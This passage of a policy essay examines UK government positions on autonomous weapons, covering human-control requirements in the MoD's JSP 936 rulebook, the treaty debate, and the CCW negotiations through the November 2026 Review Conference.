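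In *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, the committee agreed with the ministry that the right level of human control varies, and with the campaign about which factors it depends on. According to *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the report, setting a minimum level means considering how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and "when, where and for how long" they deploy it. The committee thought the ministry should do this work even though the level varies, and that human control mattered most in selecting and attacking targets. Its members were not natural allies of the campaign, and Drone Wars UK described them as coming entirely from the political and military establishment.

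The government replied in February 2024 that it was committed to meaningful human control and agreed that operators need proper training. It set no minimum level of human involvement, but described a "layered approach" in which people govern a weapon before use through testing and policy, during use through targeting procedures and preset parameters, and after use through reports and investigations. Investigations can improve the next mission and help hold someone responsible, but they give no one control over an attack that has already happened.

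The committee also asked when a weapon that keeps learning after deployment would need a new legal review. The ministry answered that "material changes" would require one, but did not say what makes a change material. It conceded that its review process would have to adapt to learning systems.

The ministry's better reason for refusing the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon was that the definition depends on what a weapon can do once activated and ignores the controls on it. A weapon whose operators had locked its autonomous mode might therefore still count. In April 2024 a defence minister told the Lords that the "key safeguard" was "not a definition or document" but human involvement throughout a system's life, and that this involvement would differ between systems (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)).

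### The rules of November 2024

In 2022 Baroness Goldie promised further detail, which the Ministry of Defence provided mainly in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal rulebook also known as JSP 936. The rulebook covers all military AI, including personnel software, and contains no list of acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The ministry explained that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thought it "much more likely" that careful work could make any given concept acceptable.

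The rulebook now requires each project to state, for every agreed use, where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is accountable, and to review this if the use changes. Teams must also define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and put measures in place to limit its behaviour. The ministry wrote that these limits "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional", which comes close to the campaign's limits on area and duration. But teams can choose which kinds of limit to apply, and the ministry sets no maximum for any of them.

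The rest of the rulebook is mostly about who must sign off. Projects rate their ethical risk after allowing for safeguards, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, gets special attention. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it. Officials can therefore stop a dangerous weapon, but the rulebook contains no rule on whether six hours is too long for one to operate over a town.

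The rulebook does imply an answer to two of Minor's questions. She had asked whether it is acceptable for users not to know which physical features a machine-learning weapon will treat as a target. The ministry wrote that explaining an individual decision by such a system can be "difficult or impossible", and that what matters is how well the system performs in tests. She had also asked about weapons whose profiles change after activation. The ministry allows AI that continues to learn in use, provided that the project plans how to control it. Burt had asked for a ban on both kinds of weapon. This is a disagreement of substance that clearer wording would not resolve. Good test results are evidence only about conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

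The ministry did not expect immediate compliance with the rulebook. In a covering note, it called the rulebook an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

Government scientists Boardman and McNeish examine control in more detail in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which sets out six dimensions that a NATO research team had developed: the user's freedom of choice, power to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The officer in the town example had plenty of freedom and time before launch, but hours later would know little about the situation below the aircraft.

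Boardman and McNeish defended control in advance, because an enemy may jam communications and some threats move too fast for supervision. But they said such control is meaningful only if it accounts for possible moral, ethical and legal contingencies. That condition is hard to meet in a town, where the contingencies include most of civilians' daily activities. The ministry funded the research, but the paper does not represent ministry policy.

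Since then the ministry has mostly filled posts and written guidance. By 2025 each of its major organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These posts fulfil much of what Baroness Goldie said about "Accountable Officers" in HL2088. The law firm Burges Salmon describes further guidance under which AI developers should consider harm from the start and document their work. *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (Langford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, asked ministers whether they were committed to meaningful human control over lethal force. The government had said in 2024 that it was committed to this, but it had still not said how much control is enough.

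### Systems that select and systems that advise

British forces use or have bought weapons that divide the work between people and software in different ways. Phalanx selects its own targets in its automatic mode, but the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition light enough to carry in a backpack, does not. Watts reported that Britain had ordered an unspecified number of Switchblades and that, according to the manufacturer, an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if a civilian appears. Company officials have also said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The ministry could fairly reply that this potential does not make the present weapon autonomous, though the campaign could still ask what would have to happen before someone removed the requirement for operator approval.

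Other systems only support human decisions. In Estonia in 2021, British soldiers tested a machine-learning tool that processed complex data to speed up planning. In 2025 the British Army returned to Estonia to test ASGARD, a network that links sensors, software and weapons so that troops can find and strike targets faster. As the Army presents it, the software helps identify targets and people decide whether to attack, so ASGARD as a whole is not an autonomous weapon system.

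A system that only advises can still weaken human control. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which a person is formally involved but has too little time or understanding to affect the outcome. Nolan told the Lords that she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting a change from a poor ChatGPT review. For software that advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends that teams identify other sources of the same information, so that they can tell how far the operator is relying on the software. But an officer with a few seconds to approve a target will have little chance to consult those sources.

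## Whether new international law is needed

The government and the campaign agree that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable. The government believes existing law already forbids them, so it sees no need for a treaty. The campaign wants a treaty that would require the states that join it to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

Minor told the Lords that the treaty would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It would also ban weapons that users cannot adequately understand, confine to a limited area and time, or otherwise keep under meaningful human control. States would have to keep all other weapons under such control.

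Britain opposed a treaty well before 2022. At an early meeting of the Geneva expert group, it was not prepared to move to a "negotiating mandate", as UNA-UK reported at the time. In its 2021 letter, which UNA-UK quoted, the ministry said that a binding instrument would be "counterproductive" if it hampered technology that helps forces comply with international humanitarian law.

In 2022, the Bishop of Oxford asked in HL2033 whether ministers would support an instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. They restated their case against one, answering that IHL already provided a "framework for regulation". They argued that because states had not agreed on definitions, "a legal instrument would have to ban undefined systems", which would affect "legitimate research". The government later added that the countries developing these weapons must help to negotiate any rules, and that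 shared norms and good practice were a better approach.

### What existing law covers

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government acknowledged that other states saw a gap in the law on autonomy, but said it saw none. States must already review each new weapon, and Additional Protocol I also requires them to have legal advisers available to commanders. The government added that autonomous systems could improve compliance with IHL by giving commanders better evidence and analysis in time to use them.

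Minor replied that IHL gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover. This hardly mattered with most older weapons, because a shell lands soon after the order to fire and close to where the gunners aimed. But the loitering munition over the town can search for six hours. If the officer treats the whole flight as one attack, a single legal judgement has to cover every vehicle that might pass.

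The government is right that existing law would cover such a flight. An officer who launched the weapon without knowing what it might hit would probably already be breaching the rules on distinction and proportionality. But specific limits are still useful alongside a general duty. Drivers have a duty to take care, and governments still set speed limits because drivers can know them beforehand and the police can check compliance afterwards. Minor's point is therefore an argument for more detailed rules, though the campaign has not proposed any figures for them.

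The government's argument does not address the campaign's complaint about weapons that target people. IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, and it contains no express rule against letting a machine select them. The campaign accepts this and wants states to change the law. In an analysis published by UNA-UK, the campaign wrote that it was "not enough" to reply that IHL does not yet prohibit such weapons. Minor pointed out that European data protection and AI laws had begun to protect civilians from harmful automated decisions, and thought people needed this protection more when the decision is to kill. Since IHL does not already deal with the problem, a government that opposes the ban has to argue against it on its merits.

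The campaign may not get this ban even if it gets a treaty. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the organisation Article 36 wrote that the draft rules under discussion in Geneva in 2025 did not include such a ban, and that this was unlikely to change soon.

### Definitions and research

The campaign called the phrase about banning "undefined systems" a mischaracterisation, because the purpose of negotiations is to develop common understandings and rules. This reply succeeds because states can start talks without an agreed definition and need one only before they sign anything. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off, in almost the same words that Minor used for weapons that target people.

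By April 2023 Britain had helped to produce a working definition, joining Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in presenting draft articles for the Geneva talks. The articles covered weapons that, once an operator switches them on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from that operator. Minor disliked the word "lethal", because death is a possible result of using any weapon, not a characteristic of some weapons, but otherwise thought the definition covered broadly the right systems.

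Agreement among six allies falls far short of agreement among all the states in Geneva. A definition this broad also includes the ship's missile defences, so negotiators would have to decide which of the weapons it covers to ban, and a poor decision could outlaw useful ones. The ministry's worry about this is fair, but it is a reason to take part when other states decide what to ban.

In 2021 UNA-UK asked the government for any studies it had done of how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians. In 2022 the campaign pointed to the government's reply to a Lords report on the law of the sea. In that reply, the government said it would legislate for remotely piloted and autonomous vessels "when parliamentary time allows", to "prevent regulatory hurdles becoming a blocker for the pace of innovation". The campaign thought this "wholly at odds" with the argument that new law on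 weapons would hold innovation back.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the campaign allowed, because a law for autonomous ships would presumably remove obstacles, whereas a weapons treaty would forbid some products. Still, the comparison shows that the government does not regard new law as bad for innovation in general. It also fits Lord Browne's argument in May 2022 that international regulation would "give our industry guidance".

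A treaty's effect on legitimate research would depend on what it banned. A ban on a technique such as machine learning would affect hospitals and shipping companies as well as armies. The campaign proposes banning certain kinds of weapon, which would mainly discourage work on those weapons. As the campaign intends, engineers would lose the market for weapons that their users could not understand.

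### States that would not join

The campaign has more trouble with the main military powers. The British government told the UN that any international rules must apply to every country that is developing autonomous weapons or likely to, and that those countries must therefore negotiate them. If Britain gave up a weapon that Russia kept, British forces might face it without an equivalent of their own.

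Minor answered that norms will develop with or without a treaty. If states such as Britain do not set them, the armies that use the weapons, including adversaries that Britain worries about, will set them through their own practice. She thought clear rules would provide an international reference point even if some major powers stayed out. UNA-UK pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Britain at first disagreed with moving the talks out of the CCW, then took part and signed both treaties.

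These precedents show that a treaty can go ahead without everyone and that Britain can change its mind, but not that the absent powers will behave differently. Russia and the United States have never joined either treaty, and several countries have recently withdrawn from the one on mines, as Swissinfo noted before the November 2026 conference. The UK Government (2025) observed in a working paper for the CCW's 2025 meeting that the convention's own, weaker protocol on mines had become more relevant, because more states would soon be bound by it alone. This supports the government's preference for rules that nearly everyone accepts, since such rules may still apply when a stricter treaty loses members.

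The ministry is right that nobody has explained how a treaty would restrain a state that refuses to join it. That weakens the case for relying on a treaty, but it does much less to support relying on voluntary norms, because a government that will not sign a treaty can also ignore a code of conduct. The best argument for a code is that it might attract the United States, Britain's closest military ally, which has been willing to discuss optional guidelines.

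A treaty's effect on Britain would also depend on its text. The government says that it will not develop weapons without context-appropriate human involvement and that no other state should either. A treaty that banned only those weapons would not make Britain give up anything it says it wants. Accepting limits that Russia rejects becomes a danger if the treaty goes further than British policy, as the campaign's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would.

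Voluntary rules have also been slow to agree, even though no parliament has to ratify them. In 2022 Britain proposed a compendium of best practices and, with the same five allies, a set of non-binding principles. Neither won consensus in Geneva, where one objection can block a voluntary text just as it can a binding one. The campaign accepts that such documents are useful for recording good practice and building confidence, but does not think they are enough to protect civilians or to ensure that weapons comply with IHL and are ethically acceptable.

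### Geneva or New York

The dispute about the absent powers also underlies the argument over where to hold the talks. According to Parallel Parliament, Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "inclusive, expert and consensus based" in November 2025 and said that its conclusions would therefore have the most meaningful impact. Because the CCW works by consensus, any rules its members agreed on would have been accepted by Russia and the United States.

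The campaign objects that this gives every opponent a veto. In the June statement, UNA-UK also said that the CCW exists to create new international law, and that Britain had praised the forum while refusing to support work on a new legal protocol there. After the CCW's 2021 Review Conference failed to agree on any steps towards negotiations, the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage".

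States can also use the rule to stop discussion. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Britain formally recorded its disappointment that members had dealt only with administration and procedure. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference, Russia said it would confirm the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against member states. If they did, Russia would regard the confirmation as "null and void", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

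Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, which can act by majority. Minor noted that states, including Britain, have made weapons treaties there before. A majority could start negotiations over Russian objections, though the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. This narrower treaty could come sooner than a broad agreement, which may never be reached.

Ministers, asked about global governance in HL2087, listed the CCW, NATO, UNESCO and the Council of Europe among the bodies through which Britain would work. The campaign urged ministers to join talks on a legal instrument wherever these began. At UN discussions in New York in May 2025, however, Britain helped to lead a joint statement that described the CCW as the world's "best opportunity" to make progress. The organisation Article 36 said the statement's real purpose was to stop states from taking up the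 subject outside Geneva. The statement would have served that purpose whatever its sponsors intended.

### Britain's record since 2022

The campaign correctly predicted in June 2022 that Britain would promote voluntary measures. Britain did so by proposing a compendium and non-binding principles.

The campaign was less accurate about the CCW, which it said could not agree on "any consensus outcome" in the political climate of the time. In November 2023 the members agreed that the expert group should formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). According to another United Nations transcript, the group's chair told the preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. States could agree as long as they left open whether the result would be binding. In April 2023 Minor had made the narrower forecast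 that the CCW would produce no legally or politically binding rules, and so far it has produced none.

More than four years later, states have not begun the free-standing treaty process that the organisation Article 36 thought might come soon.

As the campaign had observed, Annex C left Britain free to join efforts led by others. In October 2022 Britain and 69 other states endorsed a joint statement at the General Assembly. It called for appropriate human control over weapons and recognised growing support for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. The signatories included supporters and opponents of a treaty, so Britain could endorse this two-tier approach without accepting that the approach required new law.

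In UNA-UK's *Open Letter*, human rights organisations asked James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, to support the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Britain voted in favour. Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition to which the UK campaign belongs, counted 161 states in favour of the 2024 resolution and 156 in favour of the 2025 one, which looked ahead to future negotiations. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gave the count for October 2026. Because so many states vote in favour, such a vote is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty.

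In September 2025, 42 states told the CCW that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiations. France, Germany and 14 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not. The organisation Article 36 compared Britain's absence with Sir Keir Starmer's speech to the General Assembly a year earlier, in which the Prime Minister warned that countries were deploying military AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. Britain's reluctance is harder to explain by its security needs because 16 NATO governments evidently did not think that joining would endanger their alliance or their defence industries.

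The 2025 Strategic Defence Review planned for networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems and warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in using them. On 30 June 2025 an MP quoted this warning in the Commons and asked what the government was doing to prevent harm. According to Westminster Brief, Luke Pollard, the Minister for the Armed Forces, replied that Britain would obey IHL and was taking part in international dialogue on "lethal autonomy", but he did not mention a treaty.

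Markus Campbell-Savours, a Labour MP, then chaired a roundtable at Westminster on the review. According to UNA-UK, panellists broadly agreed that the CCW was inadequate, but the campaign had co-hosted the event, so sympathetic speakers were to be expected. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, explained that a decision to attack may be spread across a weapon's own software and distant computers, so it can be hard to say where the autonomy lies. This gives some support to the ministry's doubts about definitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School proposed avoiding the problem with a law that requires human control over the use of force and accountability for it, without listing forbidden technologies.

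### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their seventh Review Conference, to decide what to do with the expert group's work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules, but others had "significantly watered down" the group's final report. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, including 66 CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents.

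Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Imogen Foulkes of NPR (2026) reported that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 on the Saturday morning, the delegates announced a compromise under which they would spend two years working on rules that might or might not be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

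Accounts differ on what Britain wanted that week. By one account, it backed negotiations that left the legal form open, while the Guardian reportedly said it favoured a non-binding text. Both could be true, since a government can prefer a non-binding text and still accept talks that might produce a treaty. Either position would be consistent with Britain's support for the 2023 mandate, which had also left the legal form open.

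Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might focus on its shortcomings. The agreement gives members a deadline and a text to work on, but it keeps the consensus rule, so any member can still prevent the rules from becoming binding in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted states to draft a binding treaty within a year, regretted the decision.

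In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to move the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, the American organisation that published the piece and campaigns on the risks of AI. If states did so, Britain would have to choose between helping to write a treaty that Russia and perhaps the United States would boycott, and leaving others to write it. Britain faced a similar choice over landmines and cluster munitions, and eventually joined both treaties.
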